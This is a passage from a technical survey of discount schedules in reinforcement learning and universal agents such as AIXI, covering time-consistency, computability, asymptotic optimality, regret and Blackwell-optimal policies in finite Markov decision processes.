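The finite total weight guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum over all policies. Since there are finitely many actions and percepts, we can build a new policy from actions on which infinitely many of these policies agree, as in the proof that sophisticated agents have an equilibrium. For every n, the new policy agrees for n steps with policies whose values are arbitrarily close to the supremum. Rewards after step n can change the value by at most Γ(n+1)/Γ(1), which tends to zero because the total weight is finite. The new policy therefore attains the supremum.

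In the button environment, the same construction fails at the last step. As t grows, the plan "press first at step t" agrees with the plan never to press for more and more steps, so the construction yields the plan never to press. That plan has value 0, while the values of the plans that do press approach 1 as t grows. This can happen because, without discounting, a difference that comes arbitrarily late can still be worth almost 1.

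A fixed schedule is time-consistent and gives every policy a value in every environment, but someone has to choose the schedule. Legg and Hutter object that exponential discounting does not settle how to weigh near rewards against distant ones, and only turns the question into a parameter. They prefer schedules whose effective horizon grows with the agent's age, which the next section covers.

### Letting the discount factor go to one

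Exponential discounting gives a value in every environment for each γ below 1. Hutter expects that using the limiting policy as γ approaches 1 would meet the same problems as an infinite lifetime. In the left-or-right example, the normalised discounted value is 8(1−γ)/9 for left and 1/9 for right. Right has the higher value once γ exceeds 7/8, and the value of left tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. In other environments, the values and actions may not converge.

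The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Time-consistent? | Value in every environment? | Remaining arbitrary choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known lifetime | yes | yes | m, if nobody knows it |
| Moving lookahead | no | yes | H |
| Lookahead that grows with age | no | yes | ratio of lookahead to age |
| Lifetime to infinity | yes, if one action recurs at each history | no | which action to take if several recur |
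| Total reward at most 1 | yes, where a best policy exists | only in admissible environments | weights of the environments |
| Fixed schedule with a finite total | yes | yes | the schedule |
| γ to one | yes, if the actions settle at each history | for each γ, but not always in the limit | which action to take if none settles |

### What an infinite horizon costs in computability

No computer can run AIXI, but some uncomputable policies are further from computable than others. A policy is *limit computable* if a program's successive guesses at each action eventually settle on the right one, even though nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no program can approximate it and it can't guide practical research. They rank agents on a scale where Δ₁ means computable and Δ₂ means limit computable. Agents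 that reach only Δ₃ or Δ₄ need a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, original value | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, revised value | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Known environment that never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

These are upper bounds. For any single lifetime m, the optimal policy is a finite table that can be written into a program, so the first row concerns a program that receives m as input. In the last row, a program can ignore everything beyond the effective horizon for ε/2 and search only up to that horizon.

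A finite lifetime does not make AIXI computable. Suppose a program could compute its actions. Then a computable environment could run that program alongside the agent, give reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program outputs, and give reward 1 at every step after the first departure. AIXI always follows its own policy, so it receives 0 and learns to expect 0. But this environment has positive weight in the mixture, and in it a departure would bring reward 1 at every later step, so the expected value of departing never falls below that weight. Once AIXI expects less than this from following its policy, departing is the better action, which contradicts the definition of AIXI as the agent that always takes the best action.

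Ties between actions account for one level of the scale, because establishing that two values are exactly equal is harder than finding the larger one. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within ε of the best avoids the harder task. This sacrifices little value, since ε can shrink towards zero over time.

The infinite horizon adds another level, mainly because some programs in the mixture output a few percepts and then stop, and no algorithm can filter them all out. Distant rewards have little to do with it. Hutter's original infinite-horizon value counts a reward only if the interaction goes on forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action earns 1 and then the environment ends, while the other earns 0.01 followed by zeros forever. An agent that maximises the original value chooses the second action.

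Leike and Hutter's revised value counts every reward received, even if nothing follows it. Because rewards are never negative, the total over the first m steps cannot fall as m grows, so a program can approach the value from below. Under this definition, AIXI with an infinite horizon has the same upper bounds on computability as AIXI with a finite lifetime. For every universal machine, a version within ε of optimal is limit computable. For the original value, they construct a universal machine for which no such version exists if ε is small enough. So an infinite horizon need not make AIXI harder to approximate, although a limit-computable agent may still take arbitrarily long to settle on its next action.

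### Programs that stop predicting

The revised value in effect treats a program that stops producing output as predicting the agent's death, after which the agent receives no reward. In December 2025 Wyeth and Hutter questioned this interpretation. They know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop producing output when the agent has a real chance of dying. The missing output may mean only that the program makes no prediction about what comes next.

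One proposal is to treat a program's missing predictions as ignorance. The agent considers every probability distribution that agrees with the predictions the program does make, and values a policy by its lowest expected utility among them. This value is a *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up to 1. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as death, so interpreting the missing predictions as death or as ignorance gives the same value.

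They come apart in Wyeth and Hutter's example from the first section, where the risky action pays 2 instead of 1 but ends the interaction half the time, and the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The safe action, worth 1, was better there because the end meant death. If the end means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest reward that exists in this environment, which is 1 at every later step. The value V of always taking the risk then satisfies

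V = ½(1 + V/2) + ½ · 1,

which gives V = 4/3, and the agent takes the risk. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that such pessimism is the right response to ignorance. They also mention an older proposal, due to Ray Solomonoff, to ignore silent programs and rescale the remaining probabilities.

The interpretations also differ when rewards are negative. If all rewards are negative, death is worth more than any continuation, because it adds nothing further to the sum. The value under the death interpretation can then no longer be approximated from below in general, while the Choquet value still can be if the utility function can.

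### Utilities other than discounted reward

Wyeth and Hutter also drop the discounted sum and let AIXI maximise any *continuous* utility of the whole history. A utility is continuous if the range of values still possible shrinks to a single number as the agent sees more of an endless history. The utility need not involve rewards. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, for example, seek surprise. An optimal policy exists for every continuous utility, by much the same argument as for a finite total of weights. The undiscounted reward in the button environment is not continuous, because both 0 and values close to 1 are still possible after any number of steps without a press.

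Any discounted sum with bounded rewards and a finite total of weights is continuous, so the class of continuous utilities includes those of the usual versions of AIXI. When there are finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility has, for every ε, a step n, the same for all histories, after which no later event can change the utility by more than ε. An agent with a continuous utility doesn't need discount weights, but at the start of its life it still has a finite horizon for every ε.

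## Fixed discount schedules whose horizon grows with age

Any fixed schedule keeps the agent's plans stable, by Theorem 13. If its weights w(t) fall more slowly than exponentially, the effective horizon can grow, so the agent plans further ahead as it gets older.

Hutter recommends weights that fall with the square of time. The easiest version to calculate with is w(t) = 1/(t(t+1)), which equals 1/t − 1/(t+1). When we add up the weights from time k onwards, each subtracted fraction cancels the next added one, so the total remaining weight is Γ(k) = 1/k. After h more steps it is 1/(k+h), which is half of 1/k when h = k. If we measure the agent's horizon by how long the remaining weight takes to halve, its horizon at age k is k steps.

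The table gives the main schedules that Hutter compares, with an added column of examples.

| Schedule | Weight w(k) | Remaining weight Γ(k) | Effective horizon at age k | Horizon at ages 100 and 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known lifetime m | 1 up to k = m, then 0 | m−k+1 | (m−k+1)/2 | depends on m |
| Exponential | γ^k | γ^k/(1−γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 69 and 69 for γ = 0.99 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | 100 and 10,000 |
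| Power, ε > 0 | k^(−1−ε) | about k^(−ε)/ε | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | 300 and 30,000 for ε = ½ |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about 10,000 and 100 million |

Under a power schedule, the ratio of horizon to age depends strongly on the exponent. For t^(−1.01), ε is 0.01 and the horizon is about 2^100, or 10^30, times the agent's age. Lamont and colleagues attribute their simulated agent's early preference for small rewards under this schedule to a short horizon, but the agent's horizon was never short.

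### Patience that depends on the date

A designer might instead lengthen the horizon by raising γ as the agent ages, but any change in γ makes the agent revise some of its plans. If γ rises from 0.9 at age 1 to 0.99 at age 100, an agent that planned to take a reward of 0.95 at step 100 will, when it gets there, wait for a reward of 1 at step 101.

Under the quadratic schedule, the exchange rate between steps t and t+1 is t/(t+2), which is ⅓ at step 1, 0.9 at step 18 and about 0.98 at step 100. At step 1, the agent already uses the 0.98 rate to compare rewards at steps 100 and 101, so it plans to wait for the reward of 1 and still prefers to wait when it reaches step 100.

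The same schedule determines how long the agent will wait to double a reward. It will wait up to 4 steps if the smaller reward is due at step 10, up to 41 if it is due at step 100, and up to 414 if it is due at step 1,000. At step 10, the agent already agrees with all three figures. It is more patient about distant rewards than near ones, and it correctly predicts when its patience will grow.

### Weights from the shortest program

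Hutter has also suggested the schedule w(k) = 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the number k. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention this schedule in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, but say only that it may have nice theoretical properties. Some of these follow from standard facts about K.

First, the total weight is finite. The definition of K uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs is at most 1.

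Second, the weights 2^(−K(k)) fall at least as slowly as those of any computable schedule with a finite total, up to a constant factor. For any such schedule v, a program can contain the rule for v and then identify k with a code of about log₂(1/v(k)) bits. So K(k) exceeds log₂(1/v(k)) by at most a constant, and 2^(−K(k)) is at least a fixed fraction of v(k). This bound applies to the quadratic, power and near-harmonic schedules.

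Third, no computable function stays above the effective horizon at every age. If one did, we could use it to compute a series of dates by which the remaining weight had halved once, twice, three times and so on. We could then define a computable schedule whose remaining weight fell by only 30 per cent from each date to the next. In the long run it would fall far more slowly than 2^(−K(k)), which contradicts the second property.

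The schedule thus avoids the choice of an exponent and gives an extremely long horizon. However, no program can compute K, so no designer could calculate the weights exactly. The weights are also very uneven. The number 1,048,576 has a short program because it is 2^20, while most nearby numbers do not. The agent would therefore give step 1,048,576 much more weight than most nearby steps, for reasons unrelated to the task.

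### Average reward and later discounted value

A growing horizon also brings discounted value closer to average reward. For any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, let Uₘ be the mean of the first m rewards, and let Vₖ be the discounted value of the rewards from time k onwards, divided by Γ(k) as before. Hutter proved in 2006 that if Uₘ and Vₖ both have limits as m and k grow, the limits are equal. The theorem requires only that the weights are positive, have a finite total and never increase. It doesn't assume that the environment is a Markov decision process or that the agent can undo its mistakes.

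One limit can exist without the other, and which one guarantees the other depends on how fast the horizon grows. Hutter measures this growth by what he calls the quasi-horizon, Γ(k)/w(k), which is the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step used as much as the present one. It is 1/(1−γ) for exponential discounting, k+1 for the quadratic schedule and about k ln k for the near-harmonic one.

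- If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to age, a limit of the average reward guarantees the same limit for the discounted value.
- If it grows at most in proportion to age, a limit of the discounted value guarantees the same limit for the average reward.

For quadratic and power schedules, the average reward converges exactly when the discounted value does. Under exponential discounting, convergence of the discounted value implies convergence of the average reward, but the converse can fail. For the near-harmonic schedule, only the converse holds. If the rewards alternate between runs of ones and zeros that double in length, for example, the near-harmonic value converges but the average reward does not.

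For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average is ½, but the exponentially discounted value alternates forever, as the first section showed. Under the quadratic schedule, the value is 0.693 at step 1 and 0.386 at step 2, but 0.4975 at step 100 and 0.5025 at step 101. It converges to ½ because whether the next reward is 1 or 0 matters less and less.

The contrast is larger if each run is one step longer than the last (one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on). The average still tends to ½, since each run becomes short compared with everything before it. But the runs eventually become longer than an exponential discounter's horizon. With γ = 0.95, the value is above 0.99 at the start of the run of 99 ones and below 0.01 at the start of the 100 zeros that follow. Under the quadratic schedule, the run of 99 ones begins at step 4,852 and contains 2% of the remaining weight. The agent's horizon at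 that point covers about 40 runs, so the ones and zeros nearly balance.

The proof that the average determines the discounted value divides the weights into layers. Because the weights never increase, we can write each weight w(i) as the sum of all the later drops w(j) − w(j+1), for j ≥ i. The discounted sum from k onwards is then a sum of plain totals rₖ + … + rⱼ, each multiplied by the drop at j. Each plain total equals jUⱼ − (k−1)Uₖ₋₁. If all averages from some point on are within ε of a limit α, this gives

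|Vₖ − α| ≤ (1 + 2k·w(k)/Γ(k))·ε.

For the quadratic schedule, k·w(k)/Γ(k) = k/(k+1), so the discounted value is within 3ε of α. For exponential discounting, the same ratio is (1−γ)k, which grows without limit, so the bound eventually becomes too loose to be useful.

The condition that weights never increase is necessary. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the schedule gives every odd step zero weight, the discounted value is always 0, while the average reward tends to ½. Hutter also gives a smooth schedule, with weights that rise and fall in ever longer waves, for which the two limits differ. The theorem doesn't cover the weights 2^(−K(k)), because they sometimes increase with k.

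### Learning with a fixed or growing horizon

The theorem compares values along a single sequence of rewards. It does not show which policy an agent will choose, and an agent that has to learn about its environment can choose badly because its horizon is too short.

The simplest learning problem is a *bandit*, a slot machine with several arms (levers), each paying out with a fixed but unknown probability. A *Bayes-optimal* agent chooses its actions as AIXI does, but its mixture can contain any set of environments. Hutter cites proofs that, for any γ below 1, such an agent can settle permanently on a worse arm.

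For example, suppose arm A pays ½ at every pull, and arm B pays either 1 at every pull, with probability p, or nothing at all. A single pull of B reveals which. With exponential discounting, always pulling A has a normalised value of ½. Trying B once and then keeping to the better arm is worth

p + (1−p)·γ·½,

which is more than ½ only if p is above (1−γ)/(2−γ). For γ = 0.95 the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. An agent with p = 0.03 therefore pulls A. It learns nothing about B from this, so at the next step it has the same beliefs and the same horizon, and it pulls A again. If B in fact pays 1, the agent misses half of the available reward at every step of its life. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers the threshold to 1/101, but an agent with p = 0.005 still never tries B. When payouts are random, a run of bad luck on the better arm can have the same effect.

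Under the quadratic schedule, the present step k has a fraction 1/(k+1) of the remaining weight, so a wasted pull matters less as the agent ages. Trying B at step k is better than never trying it if p is above 1/(k+2). With p = 0.03, this holds from step 32. The best plan is to wait until step 63 to try B, because the weight on a possible wasted pull is still falling quickly before then. The agent makes this plan at step 1 and carries it out.

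Hutter proved a more general result for *ergodic* Markov decision processes with finitely many states, in which the agent reaches every state from every other in a finite expected time whatever policy it follows. If the effective horizon grows without limit, a Bayes-optimal agent that considers only such processes is *self-optimising*, meaning that the difference between its value and the best possible value tends to zero. Leike explains that, at any age, the agent could forget everything, explore the whole process again for a fixed number of steps, and then act on what it found. If exploring takes 1,000 steps, it uses half of the remaining quadratic weight at age 1,000 but only 0.1% at age one million. So in each process the agent considers, starting again eventually loses almost no value. The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well as starting again, on average over these processes,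 and the true process keeps a positive probability, so the agent's loss in the true process must also tend to zero.

With γ = 0.999, however, 1,000 steps of exploration use 63% of the remaining discount weight at any age. Leike notes that an agent with a bounded horizon can fail even in ergodic processes if its initial probabilities discourage exploration strongly enough.

### Learning in all computable environments

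The argument for ergodic processes assumes that the agent can start again, which a general environment may not allow. Leike also restates a negative result by Laurent Orseau, who showed that AIXI and other Bayes-optimal agents do not learn to act optimally in some computable environments. The proof holds for every computable discount schedule, including those with growing horizons.

Suppose an agent can earn ½ at every step or explore by entering a corridor with no reward. A corridor entered at time t is long enough to use up all but a fraction 1/t of the agent's remaining discount weight. If the agent enters corridors infinitely often, its true value on each entry is at most 1/t. Its predictions along its own path become accurate, so the value it expects on entry also tends to zero. But it always gives this environment at least its initial probability, and staying out of the corridor would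 earn ½ forever, so its best expected value cannot tend to zero. This contradiction shows that the agent enters only finitely many corridors.

So the agent enters corridors only finitely often. A second environment can behave identically until after the last visit, then make exploration lead to a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays ½ below the best possible. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The environment must compute each corridor's length, so the proof does not apply to the weights 2^(−K(k)), whose horizon outgrows every computable bound. An agent with those weights may still fail.

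Agents that explore for other reasons can do better. Lattimore and Hutter call a policy *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment considered, its value approaches the best value available from the history it has reached. A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between these two values, averaged over the first n steps, tends to zero as n grows. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

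Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under a computable schedule, no policy achieves the strong version in every deterministic computable environment, and no computable policy achieves even the weak version. Whether an incomputable policy can achieve the weak version depends on the schedule.

A weakly optimal policy exists for exponential discounting. In Lattimore and Hutter's construction, the agent goes through a list of environments and acts on the first one that fits the history. At each step i, it also has a 1/i chance of starting a burst of about log i random actions. Because an exponential discounter's horizon is constant, these bursts eventually become longer than the horizon. Infinitely many of them occur when the agent's model is seriously misleading it, and each has at least a fixed chance of including the actions that reveal the mistake. With natural logarithms, the expected time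 spent exploring is only about 95 of the first million steps.

No weakly optimal policy exists for the quadratic schedule 1/(k(k+1)). Suppose one action gives a reward of ½ and the other gives ¼. If the agent takes the worse action from some time t until 2t, it has spent half of its time so far exploring. Its average loss will not vanish if it does this infinitely often, so a weakly optimal agent must stop doing it after some date. A second environment can be identical except that it gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent has taken the worse action from t to 2t after that date. Exploring there has a value of at least ½ · ¼ + ½ · 1 = ⅝, because half of the remaining weight falls after 2t, while the agent gets at most ½.

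A horizon that grows with age therefore helps in ergodic processes, where exploration takes a fixed time, but is a disadvantage when discoveries can take as long as the horizon. Leike's thesis includes an intermediate schedule, e^(−√t)/√t, whose remaining weight is about 2e^(−√t). This weight halves when √t increases by ln 2, which takes about 1.4√t steps. The horizon is about 14 steps at age 100 and 139 at age 10,000, so it grows without limit but is a shrinking fraction of the agent's age.

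| Growth of the horizon | Example | Is a Bayes-optimal agent self-optimising in ergodic processes? | Does a deterministic policy exist that is weakly optimal in all computable environments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exponential | not in general | yes |
| Slower than age | e^(−√t)/√t | yes | yes |
| Proportional to age | Quadratic | yes | no |

The last column is for deterministic environments. A randomised policy can satisfy a different standard under any of these schedules. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected loss of value tends to zero in every environment to which it initially gave positive probability. The agent may still explore for very long periods, but the probability that it is exploring at any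 given time tends to zero.

These standards measure the agent against what is still possible after its mistakes. Once an agent enters a trap where every action gives zero reward, it counts as optimal. Leike points out that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to try the traps, because it can't know in advance that they contain no hidden reward.

### When the loss in total reward stays small

*Regret* counts what an agent loses in traps. It is the highest expected total undiscounted reward that any policy could earn in the first m steps, minus what the agent's own policy is expected to earn. If regret grows more slowly than m, the agent's average loss per step tends to zero.

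No agent can guarantee this everywhere. If one door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and nothing shows which is which, every policy has high regret for at least one arrangement of the doors. Leike proves that regret grows more slowly than m under three conditions:

- The agent's expected loss of discounted value tends to zero, as with Thompson sampling.
- The weights are positive, never increase, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than age, for every fraction ε used to define the horizon.
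- The environment is *recoverable*: if the agent switches to the best policy at time t, its expected value from then on is nearly the same as if it had followed that policy from the start, and the difference tends to zero as t grows.

Exponential discounting satisfies the condition on weights but makes recovery difficult. Suppose a mistake can put the agent ten steps away from the only source of reward. With γ = 0.95, the agent loses 40% of the normalised value by walking back, whatever its age. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, it loses about 5% at age 10,000 and less later. With quadratic weights, it loses only 0.1% at that age, but these weights fail the condition on the horizon, since an agent may repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life exploring.

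Recovery is still necessary when the environment is known. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) points out that even the policy with the highest discounted value can have regret proportional to m, because it may accept a permanent loss later for an early gain.

### The choice of schedule and starting date

Lattimore and Hutter call discounting "a major philosophical challenge", because someone still has to choose the weights. The learning results only narrow that choice. They favour different rates of growth for different classes of environment, and they concern only the distant future, so nearly all of the results would still hold if the first million weights were changed.

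Hutter says that power schedules introduce no artificial time scale. This is true of the unit of time, because the exchange rate between two dates depends only on their ratio, which is the same in hours as in seconds. But the ratio depends on when the clock starts. An agent that acts once per millisecond and starts at t = 1 on the quadratic schedule gives half of its total weight to its first millisecond.

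Suppose this agent has to make an irreversible choice at the start. One option gives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps and then nothing, and the other gives nothing for 100 steps and then 1 per step forever. The first 100 steps carry 99% of the weight, so the agent takes the first option. If its designer starts the clock at t = 1,000, those steps carry only 9% of the weight, and the agent takes the second. Both agents are time-consistent, and both have horizons that grow without limit. The designer no longer has to choose a permanent horizon but still has to choose an initial one, which can determine all the agent's later rewards in an environment with traps.

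## Letting the discount factor approach one in finite decision processes

A Markov decision process is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. These processes form a far smaller class than the computable environments, but each has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor γ above some threshold less than one. The threshold differs from one process to another.

### A discount factor for each problem

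Take the earlier choice between a steady reward and a training period, with the rewards doubled. The agent can have 1 at every step, or nothing for N steps and then 2 at every step. The normalised discounted values are 1 and 2γ^N, so waiting is better when

γ > 2^(−1/N).

This threshold, the discount factor whose effective horizon is exactly N steps, is 0.933 for N = 10 and 0.9993 for N = 1,000. Although each N therefore has suitable discount factors, no single γ below one suits every N. For example, with γ = 0.999, the agent refuses any wait of 693 steps or more.

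Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studies a similar problem in which the agent can stay where it is for a tiny reward ε per step or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 per step. It stays if ε > γ^H. With ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, it walks only if γ is above 0.9954. Denis adds that a suitable γ may not be enough if planning is approximate. In the example with N = 10, γ = 0.94 is above the threshold, but waiting is worth only 1.077, compared with 1 for the impatient policy. A planner that tolerates an error of 0.1 may therefore return the impatient policy, which earns half the average reward of the patient one.

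### Blackwell's theorem

A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to one. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove this using little more than the fact that a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots.

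The proof considers only *stationary* policies, which choose the same action whenever the process is in the same state. With n states and k actions, there are kⁿ of them. This restriction does not reduce the best achievable discounted reward, because for each γ below one some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state.

Let v be the list of a stationary policy's discounted values, one for each starting state. Let r be the list of its expected immediate rewards, and P the table of its probabilities of moving from one state to another. The Bellman equation is v = r + γPv, or

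(I − γP)v = r,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a system of n linear equations. Cramer's rule gives each value as one determinant divided by another, and both determinants are polynomials in γ. The value is therefore a *rational function* of γ, a ratio of two polynomials. In the waiting example, the two values before normalisation are 1/(1−γ) and 2γ^N/(1−γ).

The difference between two policies' values at a given state is also a rational function of γ. Its numerator has degree at most 2n − 1, so the two values are either equal for every γ or cross at most 2n − 1 times. Since there are finitely many policies and states, there are finitely many crossings. Let γ̄ be the last crossing below one. Between γ̄ and one, the ranking of policies at each state stays the same. A policy that is optimal for one discount factor in this range is therefore optimal for all of them, which makes it Blackwell-optimal.

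*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same argument divides the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal stationary policy. With infinitely many states or actions, the argument fails and a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist, although the lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* describe a queue of unlimited length that has one.

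A finite process may have several Blackwell-optimal policies, but Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that the choice between them doesn't matter, because they all have the same value for every γ, including low ones. The policies' values are rational functions of γ that agree for all γ close to one, and two rational functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

In a finite process, the limiting policy exists and is optimal. It is also time-consistent, because an agent that follows it acts exactly like an exponential discounter with some fixed, high discount factor γ.

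### Gain, bias and the terms after them

Near γ = 1, a policy's discounted value has the expansion

v(γ) = g/(1−γ) + b + c(1−γ) + d(1−γ)² + …

No higher power of 1/(1−γ) appears, because rewards of at most 1 can't add up to more than 1/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ gives the normalised value,

V(γ) = g + b(1−γ) + c(1−γ)² + d(1−γ)³ + …

The first coefficient, g, is the policy's *gain*, its average reward from the given starting state. The second, b, is its *bias*, the total amount by which its expected rewards exceed the gain. An agent that receives nothing for N steps and then 2 at every later step has a gain of 2 and a bias of −2N. If the running total of the excess keeps oscillating, the bias is the long-run average of that total. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the gain is ½ and the running total alternates between ½ and 0, so the bias is ¼. With γ = 0.95, the first two terms give 0.5 + 0.05/4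 = 0.5125, close to the exact value of 0.5128.

As γ approaches one, each term becomes negligible compared with the one before it. A Blackwell-optimal policy must therefore have the highest gain. Among policies with that gain, it must have the highest bias, and later coefficients, compared in order, break any remaining ties.

*Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions* (Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, 2025) gives an example in which comparing policies by their bias still leaves a tie. The agent chooses among three policies, each of which leads to a state it never leaves and where the reward is always zero.

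| Policy | Rewards | Gain | Bias | Coefficient of 1−γ in v | v at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 0, 0, … | 0 | 5 | −5 | 4.95 |
| B | 5, 5, 0, 0, … | 0 | 10 | −5 | 9.95 |
| C | 10, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three policies have the same average reward, although A collects only half of the available reward. Bias rules out A but not B. Only C is Blackwell-optimal, because it collects the same total as B but sooner. The limit thus keeps a slight preference for early rewards, which matters only between policies that are otherwise equal.

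This preference can be useful when a task has both a main aim and a secondary one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to describe a language model that should answer correctly as often as possible and, given that, keep its answers short. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 when it is complete. One policy is right 90% of the time after 1,000 steps, another 90% of the time after 500, and a third 80% of the time after 100. Their values are 0.9γ¹⁰⁰⁰, 0.9γ⁵⁰⁰ and 0.8γ¹⁰⁰. When γ is above about 0.9997, the second policy is best because it is the shorter of the two most accurate ones. When γ = 0.999, the third is best because its shorter answers more than make up for its lower accuracy.

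Arthur Veinott turned these successive comparisons into a hierarchy in 1969. A policy with value v* is *m-discount optimal*, for m = −1, 0, 1, 2, …, if

lim (1−γ)^(−m) · (v*(γ) − v(γ)) ≥ 0 as γ approaches one,

for every other policy's value v and every starting state. Level −1 requires the highest gain, level 0 also requires the highest bias among policies with that gain, and each further level brings in one more coefficient. In the table, B passes level 0 but fails level 1, because its value minus C's is −5(1−γ), which leaves −5 after division by 1−γ.

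A Blackwell-optimal policy passes every level. Veinott showed that checking level n is enough in a process with n states, since a policy that passes it passes all the rest. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) show that a lower level, of the order of √(n(1 + log W)), is enough if all rewards are whole numbers of size at most W.

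### How close to one is close enough

A simple method based on Blackwell's theorem is to choose a γ very close to one and solve the discounted problem. This works only if every policy that is optimal at the chosen γ is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the threshold above which this holds the *Blackwell discount factor*. They show that it can be higher than the threshold above which a given Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, and that earlier work had confused the two.

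Their example has one decision. Action a₁ gives a reward of 1 immediately. Action a₂ gives 0, then 6, then −8, and a₃ gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. No further rewards follow, so the actions' values are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

| γ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 | a₁ |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 | a₂ |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | a₁ |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | a₁ and a₃ |
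| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 | a₁ |

Action a₁ is optimal for γ up to ¼, worse than a₂ between ¼ and ½, and optimal again from ½ onwards. It is the only Blackwell-optimal action. But at γ = ¾ it ties with a₃, so a program that solves the problem for that γ may return a₃ instead. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore ¾, not ½.

As the discount factor γ increases towards one, a policy can stop being optimal and become optimal again any number of times. Grand-Clément and Petrik let one action give a reward of 1 immediately and the other give a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …. The value of the second action is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …, and with enough terms one can choose the rewards so that this value crosses 1 at every discount factor in any finite list. Finding the same optimal policy at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 therefore does not prove that the policy is Blackwell-optimal, because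 the optimal policy may change again at 0.9999.

The number of states alone doesn't limit how close to one the Blackwell discount factor can be. Suppose an agent can stay in one state with reward 0, or move to a second state with an immediate reward of −1 and then receive ε > 0 at every later step. Moving is better if γε/(1−γ) > 1, or equivalently γ > 1/(1+ε), and this threshold approaches one as ε approaches zero. Any general bound must therefore also depend on the sizes of the rewards and probabilities.

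Grand-Clément and Petrik derive such a bound for processes whose rewards and probabilities are all fractions. The last crossing γ̄ is a root of a polynomial whose coefficients become whole numbers after rescaling, and they show that 1 is also a root. A result in number theory gives a minimum distance between any two different roots of such a polynomial, based on its degree and the size of its coefficients. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore at least that far below one.

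Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan describe a process with six states, two actions and no chance events whose true Blackwell discount factor is 0.854, but for which the bound recommends a γ within 10⁻⁶⁶ of one. Allamigeon and colleagues obtain better bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which gives simpler polynomials. Better proofs can't always avoid a γ very close to one, because Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan also construct processes with n states whose Blackwell discount factor is within about 2^(−n/3) of one.

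Someone who only wants the highest average reward may not need a γ so close to one. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a result for deterministic processes with n states and integer rewards of size at most W. If 1/(1−γ) is more than 8Wn³, every optimal policy for that γ also has the highest average reward. The six-state process has rewards of up to 9, so any γ above 0.99994 is enough. A γ much closer to one is needed only to guarantee that the policy also settles every later tie correctly.

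### Computing the policy with γ left as a symbol

Discount factors this close to one can make standard algorithms slow or unreliable. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan timed value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, on a two-state process. It took 0.1 seconds for γ = 0.999 and about half an hour for γ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. A linear-programming solver gave wrong answers from γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸ upward. Policy iteration, which solves the linear equations for a policy exactly and then improves the policy, failed at 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that number to 1, and the equations then have no unique solution.

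Such thresholds can arise in models of real problems. In a simplified medical model, the states are a series of worsening conditions followed by death, and the actions are low, medium and high doses of a drug. A higher dose makes recovery more likely but gives a lower immediate reward. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan report that with more than 25 states, the Blackwell discount factor exceeds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷.

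Their 2025 method avoids choosing a number for γ. It runs policy iteration with γ left as a symbol:

1. Solve the linear equations for the current policy, which gives its value in each state as a rational function of γ.
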